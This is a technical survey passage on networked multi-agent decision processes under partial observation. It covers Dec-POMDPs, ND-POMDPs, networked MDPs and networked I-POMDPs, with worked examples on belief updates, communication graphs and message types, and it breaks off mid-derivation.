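# Networked multi-agent decision processes under partial observation: communication graphs, local observations and message types

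## Hidden state, local observations and a shared goal

A networked multi-agent decision process is a mathematical model of several agents that act in one environment, see only parts of it, and can send messages to some of the other agents. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a sensor, a router or a computer program. In the communication graph, each node is an agent, and an edge joins two agents when messages can pass between them. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists applications where agents have partial views: processing queues that see their own length and their immediate neighbours' lengths and must accept new jobs or pass them on, routers that choose which neighbour should get each packet, and robots that search for a target with noisy sensors.

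The graph makes sense only on top of a model of the environment, and that model began with a single agent.

### One agent and its belief

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and earns a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state at every step.

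In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot directly observe the state of the environment, which is therefore called the hidden state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as an MDP with a finite set of observations and an observation function O. After action a has led to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The paper's example is a robot in an office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and which sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The hidden state is the robot's true position.

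A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It needs memory, and it could remember its whole history of actions and observations, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible observations per step, there are over a million observation sequences after twenty steps, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would need an entry for each. An agent therefore usually keeps a belief instead, which is a probability distribution b over the hidden states given everything the agent knows.

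The agent updates its belief in two moves, which Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, write as separate equations. The first is prediction. The agent has taken action a and asks where the environment has probably gone, before looking:

η(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The second is correction. The agent receives observation o and reweights each state by how likely that observation would be there:

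b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) η(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, and it makes the new belief sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that runs into an end wall stays put. Suppose the agent starts with belief 1/3 in each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and moves east. Prediction gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent doesn't see the goal, so correction sets cell 3 to zero and divides the rest by 0.667, the probability of not seeing the goal. The new belief is 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief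 in cell 4 rises to 0.736.

The agent can now forget its history and keep only its belief b. A plan for the future is a rule that fixes an action for every sequence of observations still to come. If the true state is s, a plan has some expected total reward V(s), which by the Markov property does not depend on how the environment got to s. The agent does not know s, so to the agent the plan is worth Σ_s b(s) V(s), which depends on the past only through b. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same value, and the same plan is best after both. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic. To update its belief, the agent needs only the old belief, the last action and the new observation.

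The most probable state alone would be an inadequate summary because it omits the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is 51 per cent sure it is in a given place has the same best guess as one that is 99 per cent sure, but the first may benefit from stopping to read a sign. However, an agent can compute its belief only if it knows T and O.

### Several agents, one reward

The decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, puts a team in the place of the single agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, gave the definition, which goes back to 2000. In the slightly fuller form that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

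- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states s, with a starting distribution over them;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which now depends on the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, and an observation function O(o | s′, a) for the joint observation o = (o_1, …, o_n), of which agent i receives only its own part, the local observation o_i;
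- one reward function R(s, a) for the whole team;
- a number of steps (the horizon) or a discount on later rewards.

With n = 1, the model reduces to a POMDP. The agents do not see each other's actions. In Oliehoek and colleagues' version, the agents do not see the reward either, because it could reveal something about the state, and an agent should get information only through its observations.

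A local policy maps agent i's own history to an action, and a joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent. The team's goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. In the worst case, this is far harder than solving a POMDP.

Agents are restricted to their local histories during execution, when they use their policies, but not necessarily during training, when an algorithm works those policies out. Amato classifies learning methods by whether they pool the agents' information in each phase. The most common kind trains centrally and executes locally. The algorithm may use the hidden state and every agent's policy during training, but afterwards each agent has only its own information. Other methods pool everything in both phases or in neither. Planning with a known model allows the same split between phases. Oliehoek and colleagues use the full model to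 compute the joint policy in advance, then give it to every agent. During execution, each agent knows the whole joint policy but only its own actions and observations.

### Three agents in a line

In a small example, agents A, B and C sit in a line, A–B–C, so B is a neighbour of both A and C, which are two hops apart. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. Each agent receives one signal, which matches the state with probability 0.8, and the three errors are independent. At the end, C must name the state. The team earns 1 if C is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability that C is right. Without messages, A and B cannot affect the reward.

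Suppose A and B receive signal 1 and C receives signal 0. By Bayes' rule, A and B each assign probability 0.8 to state 1, and C assigns it 0.2. All three reasoned correctly from the same prior and model, and they disagree because they have different evidence. *When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to this difference. An agent would learn nothing from its neighbour's message if its belief already took in everything the neighbour knew.

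Agents with different beliefs generally cannot each act well on their own, because an agent's best action depends on the other agents' policies as well as on its own belief about the hidden state. Suppose the task is changed so that A and C must each name the state without any messages, and the team earns 1 only if both are right. C has received signal 1 and believes in state 1 with probability 0.8. If A's policy is to name whatever signal it gets, C should name 1, since that wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while naming 0 wins with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If A's policy is to name 0 regardless of its signal, C should name 0 even though its belief about the state is the same, since naming 1 can never win and naming 0 wins with probability 0.2.

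The agents in this game can also get stuck with policies that neither can improve on alone. If A and C both always name 0, the team wins half the time. If only A switched to following its signal, the team would win only when the state is 0 and A's signal is right, which has probability 0.4, and the same holds for C. If both followed their signals, the team would win with probability 0.64. The policies therefore have to be chosen together. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, accordingly hold that one agent's policy has no value in isolation.

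The decentralised tiger problem, a standard benchmark that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, has the same structure but more steps. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the treasure door together earns a larger reward than opening it alone, and opening the tiger door together brings a smaller penalty. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once is 85 per cent sure it is there, but the chance that its partner heard the same is only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Whether to open a door therefore depends heavily on what the partner would do after hearing the tiger on the right.

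Even the belief update is difficult in this setting, because the prediction step needs the joint action and agent i knows only its own part. To predict the next state, it has to assign probabilities to the others' actions, which means knowing their policies and guessing their histories. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) therefore extends the belief to cover both the hidden state and the other agents' plans for the rest of the game. This works for computing policies in advance, but it makes the space of beliefs much larger. Modeling the others' reasoning as well leads to a regress of beliefs about beliefs, which *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) notes.

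### Separate rewards and pooled information

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) differs from a Dec-POMDP only in giving each agent i its own reward function R_i. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, treat the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which all the R_i are equal. When the reward functions differ, there is in general no single best joint policy, and the usual aim is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If A in the example earned a reward whenever C named the wrong state, the three agents would be playing a POSG, and C would have to decide whether to trust A's messages.

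In the multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP), agents share a reward and pool all their actions and observations at every step. It has the same components as the Dec-POMDP, and according to Amato the only difference is in the policy, which may now depend on the joint history. The pooled team can hold one belief. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) gives its update in the single-agent form given earlier, but with the joint action and joint observation. The team is then in effect a single agent with n sets of sensors, although its number of joint actions grows exponentially with n. The state remains hidden because the pooled observations are still noisy.

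| Model | Agents | Reward | What an action may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | one | one | the agent's own history, or its belief |
| Dec-POMDP | several | one, shared | each agent's own history |
| POSG | several | one per agent | each agent's own history |
| MPOMDP | several | one, shared | everyone's history, or the pooled belief |

A team can do at least as well with pooled information as without it, because a pooled policy can ignore whatever the local policies would not have seen. So the MPOMDP gives an upper bound on the team's performance under any communication graph, and the Dec-POMDP without messages gives a lower bound, provided that messages carry no penalty and C may ignore them.

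For the line A–B–C both limits are easy to compute. Without messages, C's best policy is to name its own signal, and it is right with probability 0.8. With all three signals pooled, C should name the state that most of them indicate. The majority is right when all three signals are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The signals from A and B change C's answer only when both contradict C's own signal. They correct a wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 and overturn a right one with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, so pooling raises C's probability of being right by 0.096.

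Log-odds make the same calculation shorter. The log-odds of state 1 are ln(b(1)/b(0)), and the denominator of the correction step cancels out of this ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio by a factor for each independent piece of evidence, so each piece adds a term to the log-odds. The equal prior contributes ln 1 = 0, a signal of 1 contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and a signal of 0 contributes −ln 4. C's log-odds after pooling are the sum of three signal terms, and C names state 1 if the sum is positive. Since every signal has the same weight, C names the state that most of the signals indicate.

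The sum also determines how confident C should be. Three signals of 1 give 3 ln 4, which corresponds to odds of 64 to 1 and a probability of about 0.985. Two signals of 1 and one of 0 give ln 4, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 0.8, the same as with one signal. The signals are unanimous with probability 0.52 and split with probability 0.48, so C is correct with overall probability 0.52 × 0.985 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.896, as before. This calculation requires the errors to be independent. If A and B had read the same faulty instrument, their two signals should count as one.

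## What the edges of the graph stand for

In the communication graph, an edge is a channel for messages. In the interaction graph, an edge means that one agent's action or state changes another agent's reward or next state. Papers often draw just one graph, and a result about one kind of edge need not hold for the other.

In the original task, only C's answer affects the reward, so the interaction graph has no edge between any two agents, while the communication graph has two edges. In the changed task, A and C must both name the state, so the reward depends on their answers jointly and the interaction graph has an edge between them. A and C are the only pair without a communication channel. B has a channel to each of them but could affect the reward only by passing on messages.

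The same mismatch occurs in real networks. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) describes a wireless network in which two users are neighbours if they share an access point, because their packets collide when both send to it at once. Neighbours in this graph may have no way to communicate with each other.

A graph is connected if a path of edges joins every pair of agents. If the communication graph is not connected, some agents' evidence can never reach some of the others, but a team whose interaction graph is not connected can often plan for each connected part separately.

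The diameter is the largest number of hops between any two agents, which is 2 for A–B–C. If messages move one hop per step, every agent can have heard from every other after that many steps. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. In a communication graph, the degree determines how many messages an agent handles per step, and in an interaction graph, how many other policies it must take into account. A line of 100 agents has diameter 99 and no degree above 2. A star of 100 agents, in which 99 are each connected only to a central one, has diameter 2, but the central agent has degree 99. When agents repeatedly average their beliefs, how fast they agree depends on the mixing rate of the matrix of averaging weights.

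### Rewards that split into small groups

Planning can take much less computation when the interaction graph has few edges. *Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) introduced the ND-POMDP to exploit this. Its example is a sensor network. Each sensor can scan in one direction at a time or switch off, and two sensors with overlapping areas track a target only if both scan the overlap at the same time.

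Three such sensors, A, B and C, stand in a row. One target may appear where A's and B's areas overlap, and another where B's and C's do. The team receives a reward of 90 for tracking one target and 70 for tracking the other. A sensor that scans without success adds −5 to the team's reward, and a sensor that is off adds 0. A sensor misses a target with probability 0.2 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1.

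An ND-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP whose hidden state consists of a local state s_i for each agent and a shared part s_u that no agent can influence, such as the targets' locations. It has three restrictions:

- Transition independence: Pr(s′ | s, a) = P_u(s_u′ | s_u) × Π_i P_i(s_i′ | s_i, s_u, a_i). Each agent's local state depends on its own action and the shared part, never on another agent's action.
- Observation independence: Pr(o | s, a) = Π_i O_i(o_i | s_i, s_u, a_i), where s is the state the action has led to. Given that state, each agent's observation depends only on its own situation and action.
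- A reward that is a sum over groups: R(s, a) = Σ_l R_l(s_l, s_u, a_l), where each group l usually has only a few members.

Each group of agents is an edge of the interaction graph. If an edge contains more than two agents, the graph is a hypergraph.

These restrictions let the team's expected total reward split in the same way as the reward. Nair and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the last step. At the last step there is no future, so the value is just the immediate reward, which is a sum over groups by assumption. One step earlier, the team must add the expected future value, which is an average over everyone's next local states and observations. Consider the part of that future value that belongs to the group A–B. It does not depend on C's state or observations. Because of the two independence assumptions, C's probabilities enter the average as a separate factor, and they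 sum to one. So C drops out, and the same argument works for every earlier step. If we count each sensor's own scanning costs in one of its groups, the result for the three sensors is

V(π_A, π_B, π_C) = V_AB(π_A, π_B) + V_BC(π_B, π_C)

where π_i is agent i's local policy. If A changes its policy, only V_AB changes. To find its best policy given everyone else's, A therefore needs to know B's policy and can ignore C's completely. Nair and colleagues call this property locality of interaction. It doesn't make C irrelevant to A in the end, since C's policy affects what B should do and B's policy affects what A should do.

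With B's policy fixed, A has a single-agent POMDP to solve. Its hidden state consists of the targets' locations and B's observation history, because B's next action depends on that history. Lengthening the chain beyond B would not make this problem larger, but giving A more neighbours would, because with two possible observations per step each neighbour multiplies the number of histories by 2^t after t steps. The degree of the interaction graph therefore largely determines how hard each agent's planning problem is.

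In Nair and colleagues' algorithm, LID-JESP, every agent starts with a random policy and sends it to its neighbours in the interaction graph. In each cycle, an agent computes how much the team would gain if that agent switched to its best response, and sends this number to its neighbours. It switches only if its gain is the largest in its neighbourhood. Two neighbours never switch at once, so every switch raises the team's value. A and C are not neighbours, so they may switch in the same cycle.

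No agent can see when the whole team has finished, so each one counts the cycles in which it had nothing to gain and lowers its count to the smallest in its neighbourhood. It stops when the count equals the graph's diameter, because by then it would have heard if a distant agent could still improve. The agents do all this before execution. During execution, each sensor acts on its own observations without exchanging messages.

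On the larger planning problems, LID-JESP ran about ten times faster than both a centralised version and a version that treated every pair of sensors as neighbours. On a chain of four sensors with two time steps, it took an average of 3.4 cycles, against 4.8 when every pair counted as neighbours and 7.8 for the centralised version. LID-JESP guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. Nair and colleagues' other algorithm finds the best joint policy when the interaction graph is a tree, but it was orders of magnitude slower.

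If no agent sends messages, the task of naming the hidden state is an ND-POMDP, because the agents cannot influence the state, their signals are independent given the state, and the only group is C by itself. A message is an action by one agent that changes what another observes, so a channel from B to C breaks observation independence and makes C's value depend on B's policy. Communication therefore has to be added to the model separately, for example as a periodic exchange of histories.

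### Learning the value of each group

LID-JESP needs an accurate model of the environment. Zhang and Lesser showed how agents could learn without one in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* (2011) and in a workshop version a year later, *Coordinated Multi-Agent Learning for Decentralized POMDPs*.

The motivating case is a chain of four sensors with a permanent target in each of the three overlaps between neighbors. The targets are worth 50, 60 and 50, in order. If each sensor learns separately from its own share of the reward, sensors 2 and 3 learn to scan the middle target, and the team earns 60. Under the best policy, sensors 1 and 2 scan the first target and sensors 3 and 4 scan the last, which earns 100. Neither middle sensor gains by switching alone, because it would give up 60 for at most 50.

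Zhang and Lesser approximate the value of a joint action by a sum with one term for each group, Σ_l Q_l(h_l, a_l), where h_l is the group's pooled history of observations and actions. One member of each group learns that group's Q_l. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the group's reward plus the group's estimated future value. That future value assumes the joint action that is best for the whole team, which may not be the best for this group.

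The agents find that joint action with an algorithm called max-sum, in which they exchange numbers for each possible action. In the four-sensor chain, the pair 1–2 sends sensor 2 the value 50 for scanning west and 0 for east. The pair 3–4 sends sensor 3 the value 50 for east and 0 for west. The pair 2–3 then calculates the highest value possible on its side for each of sensor 2's actions. If sensor 2 scans west, this is 50, with sensor 3 scanning east. If sensor 2 scans east, it is 60, with both sensors scanning the middle target. Sensor 2 adds the values it receives, which total 100 for west and 60 for east, and scans west. Max-sum always finds the best joint action on a graph without cycles. On a graph with cycles it isn't guaranteed to, though it often does well.

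Zhang and Lesser prove that the method learns the best joint policy if each group's combined observations always reveal the shared state. Their experiments tested it where this condition fails because sensors can miss targets. On a network of 15 sensors with ten time steps, coordinated learning outperformed a leading offline planner after about a hundredth of the planner's computing time, and separate learning did much worse than both. On a 25-sensor grid, the planner could not handle even two steps, while coordinated learning earned almost twice as much reward as separate learning over horizons of up to 100 steps.

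Zhang and Lesser acknowledge that their comparison with the planner is uneven. Their sensors share observations within each group and run max-sum before acting, while the planner's policies use no messages during execution, so some of the gain comes from communication itself. Their method also requires a channel wherever there is a dependence, so the communication graph must include the interaction graph.

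### Influence that spreads hop by hop

Transition independence rules out many networks. Cars that leave one road enter the next, and an infected person can infect a neighbour. In the networked MDP of Qu and colleagues, each agent i has a local state s_i that it sees exactly, and

P(s′ | s, a) = Π_i P_i(s_i′ | s_{N_i}, a_i)

where N_i is the set containing i and its neighbours. In their epidemic example, a healthy node with m infected neighbours stays healthy with probability (1 − β)^m, where β depends on the node's control measures. With β = 0.1 and three infected neighbours, that is 0.729. Each agent earns a reward that depends on its own state and action, and the team maximises the average over agents.

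The k-hop neighbourhood of agent i contains every agent at most k hops away. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) defines a k-hop policy as one that chooses i's action based on the states in that neighbourhood. Qu and colleagues' agents use only their own states, so k = 0. In *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (2022), by Du, Ma and colleagues, agents choose actions based on their neighbours' states and communicate along the same edges, so a single graph defines both the communication channels and the range of each policy.

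A distant agent can influence agent i only through a chain of neighbours, which takes time. Let Q_i be agent i's expected discounted reward from a given joint state and action, with all policies fixed. Qu and colleagues' exponential-decay property holds if changing the states and actions of all agents more than k hops from i changes Q_i by at most c ρ^(k+1), for some constant c and ρ below 1.

With rewards between 0 and r̄ and a discount γ, this always holds in their model with c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. Influence spreads one hop per step, so nothing outside i's k-hop neighbourhood can affect i's reward until step k + 1. From then on the rewards can differ by at most r̄ per step, so their discounted sum can differ by at most γ^(k+1) r̄/(1 − γ).

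An agent can therefore use a truncated Q-function, which depends only on its k-hop neighbourhood, with an error of at most c ρ^(k+1). For 20 agents in a line with two states and two actions each, a full table of values has 4^20 entries, or about 1.1 trillion, while a truncated table with k = 2 has at most 4^5 = 1,024.

The guarantee is weak when agents give distant rewards a lot of weight. With γ = 0.9 and r̄ = 1, Q_i lies between 0 and 10, but the bound is 7.29 for k = 2 and still 1.09 for k = 20. Qu and colleagues get a better rate if the distribution of each agent's local state and action also converges quickly to its long-run distribution. If the distance between the two shrinks by a factor of μ per step, ρ becomes γμ. With μ = 0.5 and a starting distance of at most 1, the bound for k = 2 falls to 0.33.

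Without discounting, the delay alone guarantees nothing, so the interactions themselves have to be weak. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition for long-run average reward based on how much agent j's current state can shift the probabilities of agent i's next state, measured from 0 to 1. For every i, these numbers must sum to less than 1 over all j, including i itself, whose effect is measured through its state and action together. An agent that can fully determine its own next state breaks the condition, because its effect on itself is already 1.

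The largest degree Δ also matters, because the number of agents at distance k can grow by a factor of Δ − 1 per hop. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) requires influence to decay fast enough to outweigh this growth, so (Δ − 1)ρ must be below 1. The paper also shows that if policies read the states of agents up to m hops away, influence can travel m + 1 hops per step, and the guaranteed rate worsens to γ^(1/(m+1)), which is about 0.95 for γ = 0.9 and m = 1. A line still meets the condition at that rate, but a graph where some agent has three neighbours needs faster decay than this guarantee provides.

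Exponential decay limits only how much distant agents' current states and actions can affect agent i's own reward while all policies stay fixed. It does not imply that the best local policies are nearly as good as the best central policy. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the gap between the two for k-hop policies, but relies on further assumptions about how quickly the dependence of each agent's policy on other agents fades with distance.

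Nor does it imply that learning will find the best local policies. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, two agents each choose a or b, and the team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. If both start by choosing a with probability below one third, gradual improvement leads them to settle on b, even though the environment is fully visible. When each agent's policy depends only on its own local state, Zhang and colleagues show that learning can even stop at policies where one agent could still do better by changing its policy alone. They recover convergence to a global optimum by adding a strong bonus for randomness in the agents' choices, but this is the optimum of the objective with the bonus included.

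All of these results take the graph as given. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) instead lets any agent's transition depend on all agents and works out afterwards which agents influence which under the current policy. The interaction graph therefore depends on the agents' policies as well as on the environment. An agent can then check from local information whether k hops are enough.

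### Agents with limited sight

Agents in a networked MDP have fixed neighbours and no noisy signals. In *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, DeWeese and Qu (2025) prove a related kind of decay for agents that move and see only what is near them, using a model from their *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024). Each agent can move at most one unit of distance per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only within a dependence radius d, for example when they might collide, and can communicate within a larger visibility radius v.

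Communication also passes through intermediaries. If A is within v of B and B is within v of C, all three form a group whose members know each other's exact states and choose their actions together. The diameter of the communication graph within a group therefore doesn't limit what its members know or how they coordinate. The groups change as agents move.

Two agents in different groups are more than v apart. They have to come within d to affect each other, and the distance between them shrinks by at most 2 per step, so they have at least c = ⌊(v − d)/2⌋ steps before anything they do matters to each other. DeWeese and Qu prove that their policies fall short of the best policy with unlimited sight by at most

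β γ^(c−1) / (1 − γ)

where β depends mainly on the discount. Each extra two units of visibility multiply the bound by roughly γ. They also show that no method can do much better in general.

For small v, the bound is loose, and the earlier policies often failed in practice because agents forgot one another as soon as they were out of sight and got stuck. The 2025 policies estimate where unseen agents have gone, and this memory improved performance in most of 11 simulated grid worlds.

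This result requires strong assumptions. Agents see without error but only within a limited range, their speed is limited, and rewards depend only on nearby pairs of agents. In the basic model, agents also cannot affect each other's movements, though DeWeese and Qu extend the result to cases where nearby agents can.

The line A–B–C violates them because all three agents receive noisy evidence about one hidden state that concerns them all. Pooling helps C only when A's and B's signals both contradict its own, so hearing from B alone leaves C's chance of being right at 0.8. C gains from communication only if it also hears from A, the most distant agent, so distance is a poor guide here to whose information C can ignore.

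### Graphs that change, and two models called ND-POMDP

The communication graph varies when agents move or links fail. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) models this in a POSG by giving each step t its own graph G_t. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) instead attaches probabilities to the links, using a matrix whose entry p_ij is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given step. The agents do not know this matrix during execution. Since p_ij and p_ji may differ, a link can be more reliable in one direction than in the other.

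Suppose that in the line A–B–C, A sends its signal to B in one step and B sends both signals to C in the next. Each transmission succeeds with probability 0.9. C gets both signals with probability 0.81, and otherwise gets at most B's signal, which doesn't improve its accuracy. C is right with probability 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.096 ≈ 0.878.

The order in which channels open also affects where information can travel. If the channel A–B is open only in the first step and B–C only in the second, A's signal can reach C, even though the graph is not connected at either step. If the channels open in the reverse order, it can't. The graph that combines the edges from both steps is the same in both cases, so whether that graph is connected does not determine who can learn what.

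Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) use the name "ND-POMDP" differently, for a model whose graph changes over time. In *IMAGINE*, they train simulated drones to explore an unknown building, and formulate the task as a Dec-POMDP plus a set of possible communication graphs. At each step, the current graph has an edge between two drones if they can communicate, so with three drones there are 2³ = 8 possible graphs. The definition does not require independent transitions, independent observations or a reward that splits into groups. The drones earn a single reward for the new area the whole team discovers.

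An edge in Nair and colleagues' 2005 ND-POMDP represents a dependence between agents, while an edge in Leite and colleagues' version represents a communication channel. Locality of interaction follows only from the 2005 definition. A drone that considered only the drones in radio range when planning could choose a very bad plan, because a drone out of range may be mapping the same room and reducing the reward for mapping it.

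Leite and colleagues' drones continuously share their laser scans with any drone in range, and send their entire map whenever a connection opens. Communication accounted for up to 40 per cent of the cells the drones discovered, yet performance got worse as communication increased from none to messages over one hop to messages relayed over several hops. With optimal policies, more communication couldn't reduce performance if messages were free and the drones could ignore them. But these drones used learned policies, and the researchers suspect that they had learned to avoid areas already marked as explored. In one building, the only way to the other rooms led through a central chamber. Once the shared map showed the chamber as explored, drones may have stayed out of it and never reached the rooms beyond.

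## The networked interactive POMDP and its three message types

An agent whose neighbours also act has to predict their actions before it can predict the next state. In a Dec-POMDP, a planner can make this easier by giving every agent the whole joint policy in advance. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which has no such planner. Each agent plans alone, may have its own reward, and keeps a belief about the hidden state and the other agents. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) describes the two frameworks as complementary.

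Chen and Vasal (2020), in *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs*, placed I-POMDP agents on a communication graph and let neighbours send each other messages. They hoped the messages would replace some of the modelling of other agents, which takes a lot of computation in an I-POMDP.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent's frame defines its decision problem: its actions, its possible observations, the transition and observation functions, its reward, and how it weighs later rewards. The frame and the agent's current belief make up its type, written θ. Agent i does not know agent j's type, so i keeps a belief over interactive states, which are pairs (s, θ_j) of a hidden state and a type of j. For each type, i can solve j's problem and, if it takes j to be rational, predict that j will take one of its best actions. An I-POMDP also allows simpler models of j, such as a fixed controller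 without beliefs.

In the line A–B–C, suppose A and B have each received a signal, and B's was 1. A's belief in state 1 is now either 0.8 or 0.2, so B considers four interactive states:

| Hidden state | A's belief in state 1 | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

B therefore expects A to favour state 1 with probability 0.68.

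A could be reasoning about B in the same way, and then B needs a belief about A's belief about B. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi number these levels. A level-0 agent has a belief over s alone and treats the others as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent has a belief over s and the others' level-0 types, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works with I-POMDPs that stop at a finite level because only those are computable.

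Planning takes a lot of computation even with only a few levels. With two hidden states, a level-0 belief is a single number. A level-1 belief is a distribution over pairs of a state and a level-0 belief, and no fixed-length list of numbers can describe every such distribution. If an agent considers at most M models of the other agent at each level, it has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs to plan at level l, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

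Each additional agent further multiplies the computation, because an interactive state includes one model of every other agent. With ten models for each of four other agents, there are 10,000 combinations for every hidden state. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), one method found good policies for an agent facing four others when the problem had no special structure.

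*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the model of the other agent by predicting its behaviour as if it could see the state exactly, which allows planning in polynomial time. This assumption is reasonable when the other agent has good sensors. It would be wrong in the line A–B–C, because B would treat A's guess as proof of the state even though A is wrong one time in five.

### One message type for the whole network

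Chen and Vasal's model, the networked multi-agent I-POMDP, consists of:

- a connected graph G whose nodes are the agents;
- for each agent i, a set of interactive states, which pair a hidden state with a model of each of i's neighbours;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- for each agent, a transition function T_i and an observation function O_i, which depend on the hidden state, i's own action and its neighbours' actions;
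- for each agent, a reward function R_i;
- a message type M, which is the same for every agent at every step.

The messages M can be actions, beliefs over the hidden state, or observations. With action messages, agent i sends its neighbours the action it took at the previous step.

Limiting the interactive states to models of neighbours keeps them small, since an agent with two neighbours models only two agents, however large the network is. The drawback is that an agent doesn't model more distant agents that influence its neighbours. On the line A–B–C, for example, C models B but not A, although B's belief depends on what A sends it.

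Chen and Vasal use one graph for both communication and interaction, while noting that the two could differ. Using one graph restricts the model, because T_i cannot include the action of an agent that changes i's state but has no channel to i.

The networked I-POMDP also keeps the I-POMDP's assumptions that no agent can directly change or directly observe another agent's model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) notes that the I-POMDP builds these assumptions into its transition and observation functions. In the networked version, messages arrive through a separate channel, and a belief message reveals part of the sender's model.

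### What each message removes

For an agent i with one neighbour j, the I-POMDP belief update is

b_i′(s′, θ_j′) = β Σ_{s, θ_j} b_i(s, θ_j) Σ_{a_j} Pr(a_j | θ_j) T_i(s′ | s, a) O_i(o_i | s′, a) Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a) τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′)

Here β makes the probabilities sum to one, and the first sum runs over the types of j with the same frame as θ_j′. The term τ is 1 if agent j with belief b_j would hold belief b_j′ after taking action a_j and observing o_j, and 0 otherwise.

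For each old interactive state and each action j might have taken, agent i computes how likely the new state and its own observation would be. Then, for each observation j might have received, it computes what j would now believe.

Chen and Vasal shorten this in a different way for each message type:

- An action message replaces a_j. The sum over a_j disappears, and so does the factor Pr(a_j | θ_j).
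- An observation message replaces o_j. The sum over o_j disappears, but O_j stays, with the received observation in it.
- A belief message replaces b_j′. The whole last sum disappears, because i no longer has to simulate j's belief update.

If j has four actions and five possible observations, each type that i considers can turn into 20 new types after one step and 8,000 after three. Action messages reduce the 8,000 to 5³ = 125, and observation messages reduce it to 4³ = 64. Sending both would leave a single type, but the model allows only one message type.

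The proof for action messages starts from Bayes' rule. Write μ_j for the message and is for an interactive state (s, θ_j). Agent i wants Pr(is′ | o_i, a_i, b_i, μ_j), which is proportional to Pr(is′, o_i | a_i, b_i, μ_j). Chen and Vasal split this over the old interactive states and over j's possible actions:

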